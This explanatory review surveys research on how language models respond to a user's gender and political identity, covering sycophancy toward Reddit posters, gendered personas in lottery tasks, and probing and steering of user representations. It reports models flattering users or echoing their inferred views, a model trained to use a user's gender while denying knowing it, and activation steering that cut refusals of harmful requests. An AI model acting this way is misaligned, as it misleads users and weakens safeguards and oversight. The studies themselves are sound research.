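Real accounts of quarrels are closer to what users type, but much harder to compare. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) extended their work on social sycophancy to eleven models, including GPT-5. They compared replies to Reddit conflict posts that mention a husband or boyfriend with replies to those that mention a wife or girlfriend. The partner's gender is also a clue to the user's, since people who mention a husband are often women.

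Some models were gentler with the posters who mentioned a husband or boyfriend. DeepSeek-V3 validated the poster's feelings in 59% of those posts and in 49% of the posts about a wife or girlfriend. GPT-5 hedged its advice in 34% of the posts about a husband or boyfriend and 27% of those about a wife or girlfriend. The other published gaps were between 3 and 7 points, and one was in the opposite direction. Llama 4 Scout hedged in 83% of the posts about a wife or girlfriend and 78% of those about a husband or boyfriend. The published comparisons cover only five of the eleven models.

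In the first version of the work, Cheng and colleagues looked at outright verdicts on people whom the forum had blamed. The models were more likely than average to wrongly clear those who mentioned a husband or boyfriend, and to agree with the forum in blaming those who mentioned a wife or girlfriend.

We can call models more sycophantic toward posts that mention a boyfriend only if we trust the forum's verdicts. But Cheng and colleagues report that people on the forum are also more likely to affirm those posts than posts that mention a girlfriend. The researchers suggest that models learn this pattern from Reddit text in their training data and may then exaggerate it.

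Women's and men's posts may also differ. Cheng and colleagues cite a suggestion by O'Brien, who collected posts from the forum, that women are more likely to doubt themselves after acting assertively, and so ask about conduct that few readers would condemn. If so, the women whom the forum does blame may include more borderline cases. A model that ignored gender would then clear blamed women more often than blamed men, because the women had done less wrong.

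Prejudice among the readers would have the opposite effect. If they excuse things in women that they would condemn in men, the women they still blame would have behaved worse on average than the men they blame, and a model that ignored gender would clear fewer of those women than of the men. Nobody knows how strong either effect is, so the gap between the two groups doesn't measure the effect of gender.

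The pattern may reflect differences in subject matter. The models also wrongly cleared people more often than average when the post mentioned rent or a mother, and neither word indicates the poster's gender. Quarrels over rent may be harder to judge, and so may some quarrels with husbands. The "verdict" in these data is also just the top comment, which is the opinion of one reader that received the most votes.

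Another test by Cheng and colleagues doesn't depend on the forum being right. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of 1,591 posts from the other party's point of view, then asked the models for only a verdict on each version. On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of the pairs, ranging from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B. The measures aren't directly comparable, but 48% is a much larger problem than a gap of a few points between posts about husbands and posts about wives. The models mostly favoured whoever was telling the story. An experimenter could isolate gender by swapping only the couple's genders in each story, as Liu and colleagues did with their dilemmas.

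### Choosing lotteries as a man or as a woman

A persona can give a gender to the role the model plays. Several studies have tested gendered personas on choices between gambles, because economists have long used such choices to compare men and women. *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) used a task that the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002.

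The task has ten questions, each a choice between two lotteries. Option A is safer and pays either $2.00 or $1.60, while option B pays either $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both options, and it rises from 10% in the first question to 100% in the last. If *p* is that chance, option A pays 1.60 + 0.40*p* dollars on average and option B pays 0.10 + 3.75*p*.

| Question | Chance of the higher prize | Average value of A | Average value of B |
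|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

Somebody who cares only about average winnings chooses A four times and switches to B at the fifth question. A more cautious person switches later. Choosing A six times, for instance, means giving up an average of about 18 cents on question 5 and 51 cents on question 6 to avoid the risk of winning only 10 cents.

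*A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (2023) confirms that most people choose A at least five times. But it disputes what the count measures, because it found no correlation between the number of safe choices and the shape of people's preferences for money. A higher count is therefore best read as caution on this task, not as a general trait.

*Price risk aversion vs payoff risk aversion* (2025) summarises Holt and Laury's original finding that multiplying the prizes by 20 to 90 made people more cautious when the money was real, but made little difference when it was hypothetical. A model playing a paid participant is never actually paid, so the fair comparison is with people choosing between hypothetical prizes.

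Mazyaki and colleagues gave ten models the task 35 times under each of several instructions, including "you are a woman. A female human" and the equivalent for a man. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek Reasoner chose more cautiously as women. Grok-3 may have done the opposite, and the Llama models were inconsistent. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini barely reacted to gender. They tended to work out the average values and switch at the fifth question, so a persona could make little difference.

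These results are suggestive at best. Mazyaki and colleagues measured the differences between average choices but did not test whether they were larger than chance would produce. Some of their models also responded oddly to much plainer instructions. DeepSeek-chat, for example, took risks when told to be "highly cautious and risk-avoiding". If a model can do the opposite of what it is told, a change in its answers when it is told "you are a woman" may not reflect anything it has learned about women.

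Other experiments found no gender difference in similar tasks. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) had Qwen2.5-32B choose between gambles and guaranteed payments, 100 times for each gamble. The model played as itself, as Joseph (he/him) or as Kelly (she/her). The researchers used its answers to estimate its loss aversion, meaning how heavily it weighs a loss against a gain of the same size. People score about 2.25. Qwen scored 1.54 as itself and 0.80 as either Joseph or Kelly, so in both roles it gave losses less weight than gains.

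The persona therefore changed the estimate a good deal, but its gender made no difference. Without Joseph for comparison, the change would have looked like an effect of the persona being female. The estimates for losses are suspiciously round (0.800, 0.600 and 0.700 for both roles), so the fitting procedure may have run into a limit, which could hide a small difference between the roles. The estimates for gains are less round and also almost identical.

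*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) similarly found that two models showed no significant difference between male and female personas in loss aversion or attitudes to risk.

Corazzini and colleagues found small shifts in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and, if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Gemma 7B offered between 46% and 48% of the sum whatever the genders of the two players. The lowest offer it would accept was very slightly higher when it played as a man (1.52 units, against 1.46 as a woman, with sums of 2 to 10 units). The researchers suggest that gender matters in social situations and not in abstract gambles. But Gemma played only the ultimatum game and Qwen only the gambles, so the difference could just as well be due to the models.

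### Why accurate role-play is not sycophancy

Telling a model to answer as a woman changes the question from "Which lottery is better?" to "Which lottery would a woman choose?" The new question has a factual answer, which researchers can look for in data on real women. If women choose safer lotteries more often than men on average, a model that does the same when answering as a woman is doing what the user asked. Its answer hasn't moved towards the user's beliefs or wishes, because the user hasn't expressed any.

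The model would be sycophantic if a researcher wrote in the prompt that he expected women to be more cautious, and the gap between the male and female personas then widened. The data about women would not have changed, so the extra gap would come from the researcher's opinion. Researchers could detect this by comparing matched prompts with and without the opinion.

Role-play can still be inaccurate or stereotyped. The human averages are also uncertain. Mazyaki and colleagues treat women's greater caution as well established, though variable across situations, while Corazzini and colleagues also cite research that found negligible differences. Mazyaki and colleagues compared the models with Holt and Laury's average for men and women combined. They can therefore say that two models shifted in the direction usually reported for women, but not whether the shift was the right size.

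Models can also get the overall level of caution wrong when imitating people. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared answers from GPT-4o and o1-mini with those of people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. The models were more cautious than the people, especially o1-mini.

A model could match the average answers of men and women and still misrepresent how much individuals vary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that women choose the safe lottery 6 times on average and men 5 times, but that individuals of both sexes range from 3 to 9. A model that always chooses it 6 times when playing a woman and 5 times when playing a man matches both averages, but it turns a modest difference between groups into a rule about every member. Anyone could tell the persona's gender from a single run, which would be impossible with real people.

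For the same reason, the averages are a poor basis for advice. When a woman asks which lottery she should choose, her savings, her debts and how much a loss would bother her are better reasons for adapting the answer than other women's tendency to prefer the safe one. She can state all three without mentioning her gender.

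## Whether models hold an internal representation of the user's gender

Nearly all the experiments so far compare a model's prompts with its answers. One explanation for gendered answers is that the model infers the user's gender from the conversation, stores the inference in its activations, and bases part of its answer on it. Researchers call such a stored inference a user model. A simpler explanation is that the words in the conversation affect the answer directly. A model could recommend dresses after a chat about make-up without inferring anything about the user.

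If the model stores the user's gender in one place, an engineer who wants to correct the answers can change it there. Otherwise, each misleading cue may need its own fix.

### How a linear probe reads an activation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from 2023, the list has 5,120 numbers.

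A linear probe is a separate, very simple classifier that researchers train on such lists. A probe for female users multiplies each activation *x* by a weight *θ*, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

P(female) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀))

Training adjusts the probe's weights until its probabilities fit a set of labelled conversations, and leaves the language model unchanged. Suppose a layer had only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5. The weighted sum is 2.5, which the probe converts to a 92% chance that the user is female.

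Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had no real chats with these labels, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write conversations with imaginary users. The instructions for gender included "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." The researchers kept 480 of the resulting 2,400 conversations for testing.

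The researchers trained two kinds of probe. For the reading probe, they added the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" to the conversation and took the activations at its last token. For the control probe, they took the activations at the end of the user's last message. The reading probe identified the gender in 94% of the test conversations and the control probe in 91%. Across all four attributes, accuracies ranged from 91% to 98%.

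The reading probe's result is harder to interpret because the added sentence calls for a gender as the next word, which may lead the model to make an inference it wouldn't make while answering an ordinary question. The control probe is closer to the mechanism in dispute.

### How much the wording gives away

A model computes its activations from the prompt, so a probe can't find information that the prompt lacked. Probe accuracy generally rose in later layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. In *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), Garg tested how well the raw text alone predicts the labels. His classifier uses no language model. It counts words, pairs of neighbouring words and strings of two to four characters, then learns which counts go with which label.

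| Attribute | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 97% | 95% |

The classifier did about as well as the probes. For gender, its 95% confidence interval runs from 89% to 94%, which includes both probe scores. The reading probe's lead of two percentage points is about ten of the 480 test conversations. The classifier did just as well on age and almost as well on gender when it saw only the user's messages, so the clues were in what the imaginary users wrote.

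Garg proposes judging every probe against two reference points. The floor is the score that a simple description of the input achieves, here the counts of words and characters. The ceiling is the best score anyone could achieve from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the measure is the share of it that the probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

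Nobody knows the ceiling for gender in these conversations, so Garg set it at 100%, which leaves only 8 percentage points of headroom. The reading probe recovers 0.27 of that headroom. The control probe scores −0.09 because it did slightly worse than the classifier. (The rounded figures in the table give 0.25 and −0.13.) With so little headroom, one more percentage point of accuracy adds about 0.13 to the result, so Garg relies on the plain comparison of accuracies.

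The probe accuracies therefore don't establish that Llama-2-Chat had a user model, though Garg acknowledges that they don't refute it either. The imaginary users were meant to reveal their gender, so the probes would have scored about the same whether or not the model inferred it. A better test needs conversations whose wording reveals little about the user's gender.

Probes can pass a test of that kind. Garg also examined published probes for whether a statement is true. Those trained on sentences that compare numbers correctly classified 97% of statements about Spanish–English translations. A classifier trained on the wording of the same number sentences scored 49%, about the same as guessing.

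Part of the gender data may already be hard enough for a useful test of a probe. The wording classifier reached 95% on the conversations written by GPT-3.5 but only 77% on those written by Llama-2-Chat. When trained on the GPT-3.5 conversations and tested on the Llama ones, it scored 76%, only one point lower than when trained on Llama's own. For gender, this small difference casts doubt on Garg's conclusion that some of the clues come from the style of the model that wrote the conversations. The Llama conversations may just contain fewer clues. A probe could beat the classifier by up to 23 points on them, but the published probe scores combine both sources.

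Chen and colleagues also tested their gender probes on real comments by 3,044 Reddit users, without retraining. The average of the accuracies for men and women was 85% for the reading probe and 70% for the control probe. This is stronger evidence than the synthetic test because the probes can rely less on quirks of the invented conversations. But people on Reddit also mention husbands, wives and their own gender, and Garg covers only the synthetic conversations. Without a wording baseline for the comments, it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from the model's internal representation rather than the wording itself.

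### Separating stated gender from stereotyped topics

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, objected earlier that the synthetic conversations convey the user's identity mostly through stereotypes, so they wrote the user's messages from templates instead. A user either states a gender at the start or just says hello, then asks about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits for six rounds. The topics are either neutral or stereotypical, such as beer for men and clothing design for women.

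They trained their probes only on the opening messages, with an extra "no information" category for users who had stated nothing. Those messages don't mention beer or clothing design. So if a probe shifts towards "male" after a conversation about beer, the association can't have come from its training labels and more likely comes from the language model. This design avoids much of the problem that Garg later identified.

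The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the user hadn't stated a gender, stereotypical topics shifted the probes' readings in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B towards the corresponding gender. In OLMo 2 7B, topics associated with women made no significant difference. Stating a gender reduced the topics' influence but didn't remove it. When topics conflicted with the stated gender, the probe on Llama gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

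A probe trained only on opening messages may still be inaccurate on longer conversations. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They took real chats and adversarial prompts, then asked the same model multiple-choice questions about the user. They call the probabilities it gave to the options its "beliefs". These beliefs can be wrong about the user, since they reflect only how the model answers.

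Holmov and colleagues then trained probes on explicit statements about the user, following the approach of Neplenbroek and colleagues. On an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, these probes scored at least 0.98 on similar statements but only 0.39 to 0.43 at predicting the model's beliefs in the collected conversations. Probes trained on those conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72. These scores are averages over 13 attributes, including gender, so they don't show how large the drop in accuracy is for gender alone.

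The low scores could mean that the probes fail outside their training material, or that a model's multiple-choice answers differ from whatever the probes detect. Holmov and colleagues compared their probes with random vectors, not with a classifier based on the wording, so word counts might also predict the model's multiple-choice answers quite well.

### Whether models use what the probes detect

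A model's activations can contain information that has no effect on its answers. Steering tests for an effect by changing the activations while the prompt stays the same. Chen and colleagues added a fixed vector to the activations:

new activations = old activations + *N* × *v*

Here *v* is the direction given by the probe's weights, and *N* sets the strength of the push. They applied the push in ten layers each time the model produced a token. For a first date, the model suggested jeans and a button-up shirt when pushed towards "male", and a blouse and skirt or a sundress when pushed towards "female".

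They repeated this for 30 questions whose answers might depend on gender. GPT-4 then judged which reply in each pair went with which gender. It was right for 93% of the questions with the control probe's direction and 80% with the reading probe's, where guessing would give 50%. The reading probe was better at detecting gender but worse at changing the answers, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much its direction affects the answers.

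One part of Garg's criticism doesn't apply to these results. Both replies in a pair came from the same prompt, so clues in the prompt can't explain the difference between them. Chance is also unlikely to explain 28 correct pairs out of 30. Garg says that his method doesn't test whether the internal representation affects the model's replies.

But his criticism does raise a doubt about what the direction represents. The probe learned it from conversations full of gendered topics, so it may stand for feminine or masculine subject matter in general. Adding it could make "blouse" more likely in anything the model writes, even without any inference about the user. One way to check would be to steer the model towards a female user and ask what the user's brother should wear. If the direction represents the user's gender, the clothes suggested for the brother shouldn't change.

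The experiment also doesn't show that the model uses this direction in ordinary conversations, because the researchers changed the activations themselves. They could test this by removing the direction from normal activations and checking whether a known difference, such as the gap in salary advice, shrinks. The 30 questions provide little evidence about such advice, since many concerned clothes, hair, make-up or shaving.

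Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard that showed users the probe readings and let them change the readings by steering the model. Of the 19 people who tried it, three reported longer and more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. One woman wondered why the chatbot hadn't recommended hiking when the setting was female. These reports suggest effects worth testing, but they come from a few conversations, and the researchers didn't count how often answers change for other reasons.

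Holmov and colleagues found a more effective way to steer. They use two copies of the same model. The first reads the conversation, and a trained matrix *A* compresses its activations into a user vector of 128 numbers. The second copy sees only a question about the user. A second trained matrix, *B*, adds the information from the user vector to its activations:

user vector = *A* × activations of the first copy

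new activations of the second copy = old activations + *B* × user vector

Training adjusts the two matrices until the second copy's answers match those the model gives when it has the whole conversation. The vector is the second copy's only source of information about this user, so it has to contain the information needed to match those answers.

The researchers change "male" to "female" by adding the difference between the two groups' average vectors. Across all 13 attributes, this steering changed 78% of Llama 3.1 8B's multiple-choice answers about the user, compared with 21% for steering with the uncompressed activations and 13% for steering in a random direction. Steering one attribute also changed answers about the others 37% of the time, so the method doesn't isolate gender cleanly.

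The 78% also comes from the type of question used to train the matrices. It shows that the method can change the model's answers about the user, but the effect may not carry over to other replies. Holmov and colleagues give examples where it does, including a story whose main character changes gender, but they don't report how often this happens.

Steering the model's representation of the user's intent from adversarial to benign reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 62%. Steering its representation of the user's gender from female to male had about the same effect as steering in a random direction, so the gender representation didn't seem to matter, at least in that test.

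Neplenbroek and colleagues used steering to correct stereotyped inferences. When the topics of a conversation conflicted with the identity the user had stated, they pushed the model's activations towards the stated identity. The model then gave the user's own group the highest probability in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. These results cover age, race and socioeconomic status as well as gender. The answers also mentioned the stated group more often. If the push was too strong, the model replied with only the group's name.

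The correction didn't work for users who hadn't stated an identity. Steering towards "no information" generally made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often when they gave advice or wrote stories. So steering could replace a wrongly inferred group with the right one, but it couldn't reliably remove the group's influence on the answer.

### Using the user's gender without naming it

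When Chen and colleagues asked Llama-2-Chat directly for the user's gender, it declined to guess in 88% of conversations. But when they started its reply with words that called for a gender, it gave the right one 86% of the time. Because this test didn't rely on a probe trained on labelled conversations, it is good evidence that the model could infer gender from these texts. It doesn't show that the model infers gender when the conversation doesn't call for it.

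The newer models behaved similarly. After stereotypical conversations with users who hadn't stated an identity, Neplenbroek and colleagues asked the models directly about the user. The models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers, even where the probes had shifted substantially. But when the topics conflicted with the user's stated gender, Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender in 7.8% to 26.3% more of its answers to less direct requests, such as for advice or a story.

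*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can consistently use a user's gender while denying that it knows the user's gender. The researchers trained versions of Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions for which the user's gender mattered, such as ones about health guidelines. Every answer suited a woman in one version and a man in another. The researchers used further examples to train the models to deny knowing the user's gender. They also mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat to keep the activations from being unrealistically easy to read.

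The trained models then answered new gender-dependent questions about as well as the original model did when the prompt stated the gender. When asked for the user's gender, the female version replied that it had no information. But when the researchers translated activations from a middle layer during that reply into the words they made likely, they found signals for "female".

Cywiński and colleagues gave such signals to a smaller model, which had to guess the user's gender. On ordinary questions, it guessed better with the signals than with only the question and answer. Signals from the original Gemma didn't help, so the useful ones came from the extra training. When questions asked for the gender directly, supplying the start of a reply for Gemma to continue worked even better, and the smaller model guessed correctly more than 90% of the time.

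These models show that a model can secretly use a person's gender, but not that ordinary models do. They learned both the use and the denial in a single round of training, from examples chosen to teach them. The gender was also the same for every user of a given version, so the models never had to infer it from a conversation.

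## When a user's identity suggests an opinion to agree with

In 2022, Perez and colleagues put short biographies of users before questions, and language models tended to give the answer that such a user would prefer. A biography can mention gender, age, job and politics at once, so this result alone doesn't show which detail changed the answer.

Still, the result suggests how gender could cause sycophancy when the user has expressed no view. Suppose a woman mentions her gender and asks whether employers should have to offer paid parental leave. The model infers from her gender that she probably favours it, and answers in favour as if she had said so. If she had written "I think they should", the model could have agreed without inferring her view. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls agreement with an inferred view identity-only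 sycophancy, and agreement with a stated view opinion-only sycophancy.

### How to tell that a guess is at work

A political label might change a model's answer by making one side's vocabulary and arguments more likely, whoever the label describes, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the model guessed the user's opinion. An experimenter could test this by attaching the label to somebody else, as in "my neighbour is a conservative". If the model changes its answer to agree with the user, it should change it much less when the label describes the neighbour.

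Another test is to ask the model separately to guess the user's opinion. If the guess affects its answers, they should shift towards it on questions where the guess is definite, even when it is wrong. Finally, the user can state an opinion that is unusual for her group. If the model used the identity label only to estimate her opinion, the label should then stop affecting its answers.

A rough calculation explains why researchers mostly run such tests with politics and not with gender. Let *p* be the probability, in the model's estimate, that the user favours a policy. Let *a* be how far the answer moves towards a user who certainly favours it, and suppose it moves equally far the other way for a user who certainly opposes it. The average shift is then

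*p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *a* = *a* × (2*p* − 1).

To take an example with invented numbers, the model might be 95% sure that a socialist favours higher taxes on the rich, and 5% sure that a conservative does. The shifts are 0.9*a* and −0.9*a*, so the two answers are 1.8*a* apart. If the model's estimates are 55% for a woman and 45% for a man, the answers are only 0.2*a* apart. An experiment could easily detect the political difference and miss the gender difference, which is one-ninth as large.

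The calculation depends on the model's estimate of how much women and men disagree, which may be too high. If it is, the model's answers to women and men would also differ too much.

Models can guess a person's politics from indirect evidence. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested two models on posts from Debate.org and Reddit, and both could reliably identify the writer's political side even from discussions that weren't explicitly political. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's answers matched the politics implied by invented personas who never stated them, though the comparison was qualitative and some of the variation between answers was random.

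### Telling a model which side the user is on

*LLMs are ideological chameleons* (Soares, de Almeida and colleagues, 2026) tested how a political label alone changes the answers of 21 models in Brazilian Portuguese. The test used 56 pairs of opposing statements on topics such as welfare, security and the environment. Language models wrote the statements, and the researchers kept a pair only if three other models agreed which statement was left-wing and which was right-wing. Each tested model rated every statement separately, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The system prompt was either empty or said that the user identified with the left or with the right.

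For each condition, the Ideological Position Index averages a simple difference over all the pairs:

index = average of (rating of the right-wing statement − rating of the left-wing statement)

The score runs from −4 to +4. A model that agrees with a left-wing statement (+1) and is neutral on the opposite right-wing statement (0) scores −1 on that pair. If the user is right-wing and the model disagrees with the left-wing statement (−1) and agrees with the right-wing one (+1), the score becomes +2, a shift of three points. The "chameleon index" adds the sizes of the shifts for a left-wing user and a right-wing user, so it runs from 0 to 8.

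All 21 models moved towards the user's side. Without a label, every model except Grok 4.1 Fast scored below zero, but when the user was labelled right-wing, the vast majority scored above zero on the same statements. Random variation can't explain this, since the standard deviation across repeated runs was at most about 0.15 points. The shifts were largest on the economy and security, and smallest on corruption and democratic institutions. Larger models didn't shift significantly more or less than smaller ones.

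Soares and colleagues warn that the scores below zero don't prove that models are left-wing. The right-wing statements may be worded less persuasively or more harshly, so even a balanced model would score below zero. They manually checked that the statements in each pair were similar in length, tone and syntax, but this can't guarantee that they are equally persuasive. A model that scores zero agrees equally with the left-wing and right-wing statements in this set, but isn't necessarily at the political centre.

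The comparison between users is safer because the statements stay the same, but a model's starting point still affects how far it shifts for each user. Most models moved further for right-wing users than for left-wing ones, but a model that starts at −1 has only 3 points of room on the left and 5 on the right. If it moves to −2 for a left-wing user and +2 for a right-wing user, it shifts 1 point for the first and 3 for the second, even though both answers are equally far from zero.

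A low chameleon index can also mislead, because a model that agrees with nearly every statement has little room to favour the user's side. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with more than 90% of the statements in every condition, so it must have agreed with both sides of at least 80% of the pairs. Its index was one of the lowest, which Soares and colleagues take as a sign of a more stable position.

### When the label and the user's opinion conflict

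Soares and colleagues gave models a label but no stated opinion, so they couldn't compare the effects of the two. Fu and colleagues varied them separately. They wrote 450 short news items on American policy questions, each with evidence for both sides, and asked 13 models to comment. Some prompts described the user as one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center, such as "Committed Conservatives". Others included a first-person argument for one side, or both the description and an argument. Three language models rated each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

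The description alone shifted all 13 models significantly. Kimi K2.5 moved the most, giving right-leaning and left-leaning users comments that were 15.8 points apart on average. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 4.6 points. When users stated an opinion, Llama moved 10.3 points toward the user's side, while Kimi moved 5.2 points away from it. Across the 13 models, those that reacted most to the description tended to react least to a stated opinion (a rank correlation of −0.76).

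This result fits poorly with the theory that models guess a user's opinion and then agree with it. These labels make the opinion easy to guess, so a model that agrees readily with stated opinions should also agree readily with guessed ones. Instead, as one effect rose, the other fell. Some models may have taken the description as a guide to the audience they were writing for. The prompt described their task as "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below", which invites commentary tailored to that user.

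The placement of the cues may also have contributed, because the description was in the system prompt and the opinion was in the user's message. When Fu and colleagues swapped the placement for two models, both cues still had significant effects, so placement can't be the whole explanation. But a test of two models isn't enough to tell whether placement affected the ranking of all 13.

The cues conflicted when a "Committed Conservative" argued for the left-wing side. GPT-OSS-120B still moved 6.8 points to the right, and Kimi moved 6.9. A response that moves away from the user's stated view and toward their label is stereotyping, not sycophancy. Kimi's result is ambiguous, though, because Kimi also moved against users who gave an opinion without a label. The exact sizes of these shifts are uncertain because GPT-OSS-120B was one of the three judges and the judges agreed less on prompts with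 both cues.

When given both an identity label and a stated opinion, most models followed the opinion. The two cues together shifted answers about as much as the stronger cue did alone, and much less than the sum of their separate shifts. This is consistent with a label adding little once the user has stated a view, but the scale stops at 10, which also limits how far two large shifts can add up.

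Shifts caused by the description were harder to notice than those caused by the opinion. The judges marked 18% of comments as ignoring trade-offs when the prompt included neither, 30% when it included the description and 38% when it included the opinion. A user who only describes herself may therefore get a slanted answer that still looks balanced.

### Real conversations and memory profiles

People rarely introduce themselves to a chatbot with a political label, but they reveal a lot about themselves over time. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, and the researchers then gave these conversations to other models as context for new questions.

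One set of questions tested whether models guess a user's politics and reflect them. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten issues, including immigration and taxes. The students rated each explanation from 1 to 4 for how well it matched their own views, without knowing which ones the models had written using their conversations. They also rated the models' written guesses about their politics. GPT 4.1 Mini's guess was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students and Claude's for 45%. Claude often declined to guess when the chats had been about topics such as statistics.

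Adding the conversation made explanations match the students' views better only when the model could guess those views. Compared with no guess, a very accurate guess was associated with a rise in the match of about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.25 for GPT 4.1 Mini. These results come from real users and are consistent with the guess mattering, but they are correlational. Nobody assigned students to have views that were easy or hard to guess, and those who discussed politics with the chatbot may differ in other ways.

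The students rated the two explanations of an issue differently 48% of the time. It is unclear how much of that was chance, because they never compared two explanations that were both written without context. Even without context, one explanation of election integrity might propose voter identification and another might propose paper ballots.

The other questions were about personal conflicts. Jain and colleagues took ten Reddit posts in which the forum had blamed the poster and rewrote them as questions any student might plausibly ask. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table gives each model's rate of sycophantic answers without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, with three kinds of context. The unrelated chats were synthetic conversations with no information about the student. The memory profiles were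 summaries of the student's personality, drawn from the real conversations.

| Model | Rate without context | Unrelated chats | Student's own chats | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | no clear change | no clear change | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | no clear change |

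For GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, unrelated chats raised the rate about as much as the student's own chats did. Much of that increase therefore can't come from information about the student. The memory profiles had far larger effects on Claude and Gemini, but those profiles came with an instruction to respond in line with the user's personality. A fairer test would give the same instruction with a stranger's profile. If the rate rose just as much, the instruction would be responsible rather than the facts about the user.

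### Personas in advice and in debate

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, compared tasks in which the model gives advice with tasks in which it debates the user as an equal. They tested nine models on five datasets. They personalised each prompt by adding one of 500 invented user profiles, which specified gender, age, education, employment, income level, personality and intelligence. GPT-4o-mini then compared the personalised answer with the generic one. If the profile made no difference, GPT-4o-mini would pick the personalised answer 50% of the time.

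| GPT-4o-mini judged that the personalised answer... | Personal advice | Judging a user whom Reddit had blamed |
|---|---|---|
| validated the user's feelings more | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| hedged more | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| accepted the user's framing of the problem more | 26.8% | 50.9% |

On personal advice, the profile made eight of the nine models gentler but also more willing to question how the user had framed the problem. The effect was strongest in Grok 3 Mini, whose personalised answer was the more accepting of the framing in only 15.8% of comparisons. When asked who was at fault in a conflict, the models showed no consistent change in how much they blamed the user.

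The advice result may be weaker evidence of independence than Kelley and Riedl take it to be, because a model can use a profile to reframe the question whether or not the profile is relevant. If an anxious user asks how to avoid regretting a large purchase, the model might address her anxiety instead of the purchase. It would then be challenging her framing, but only because it had stereotyped her.

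In debates, the user told the model "I strongly agree" or "I strongly disagree" with its argument. GPT-4o-mini judged the personalised reply more "open" in 70.4% of comparisons, with averages for individual models and statements ranging from 55.2% to 85.0%. Openness here means more hedging, more questions and less confidence. The personalised reply was judged more open nearly as often when the user agreed with the model (68.1%) as when the user disagreed (72.6%). Since a model can't give way to someone who already agrees with it, the result looks more like a softer tone than a change of mind.

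Ten-round debates tested directly whether Qwen3 235B would give up a position it had to defend against a second copy of itself playing the user. Knowing the user's profile didn't make it give up the position significantly more often. It gave up more often when the opponent built its arguments around invented personal experiences, but those arguments also differed in content, not just in how personal they were. When the user insisted on a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions in law and philosophy, adding a profile generally made no difference. On the law questions, Mistral Small adopted the wrong answer less often with a profile (57.2%) than without one (67.8%).

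It is unclear whether the model's role causes these differences. Kelley and Riedl measured acceptance of the user's framing in the advice tasks and openness in the debates, so the questions and the measure changed along with the role. Asking the same questions in both roles and scoring the answers the same way would isolate the effect of the role.

### What this implies for gender

None of these experiments separately tests whether a model guesses a user's opinion from their gender. Kelley and Riedl come closest, with profiles containing only age, gender, education, employment and income level. With one of these profiles, Qwen3 235B's reply to a user who disagreed was more open than the generic reply in 83.5% of comparisons, against 50.0% with an irrelevant text about Washington DC. Kelley and Riedl say in their abstract that demographic information alone doesn't drive the effects, but on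 this measure it had almost the same effect as a full profile (84.5%). However, the profile added all five facts at once and was compared with no profile, so the result doesn't show that women and men got different replies.

They could answer that question with their existing data. Each of the 500 profiles had a randomly assigned gender, independent of its other traits, so comparing the replies to male and female profiles would give a fair estimate of gender's average effect.

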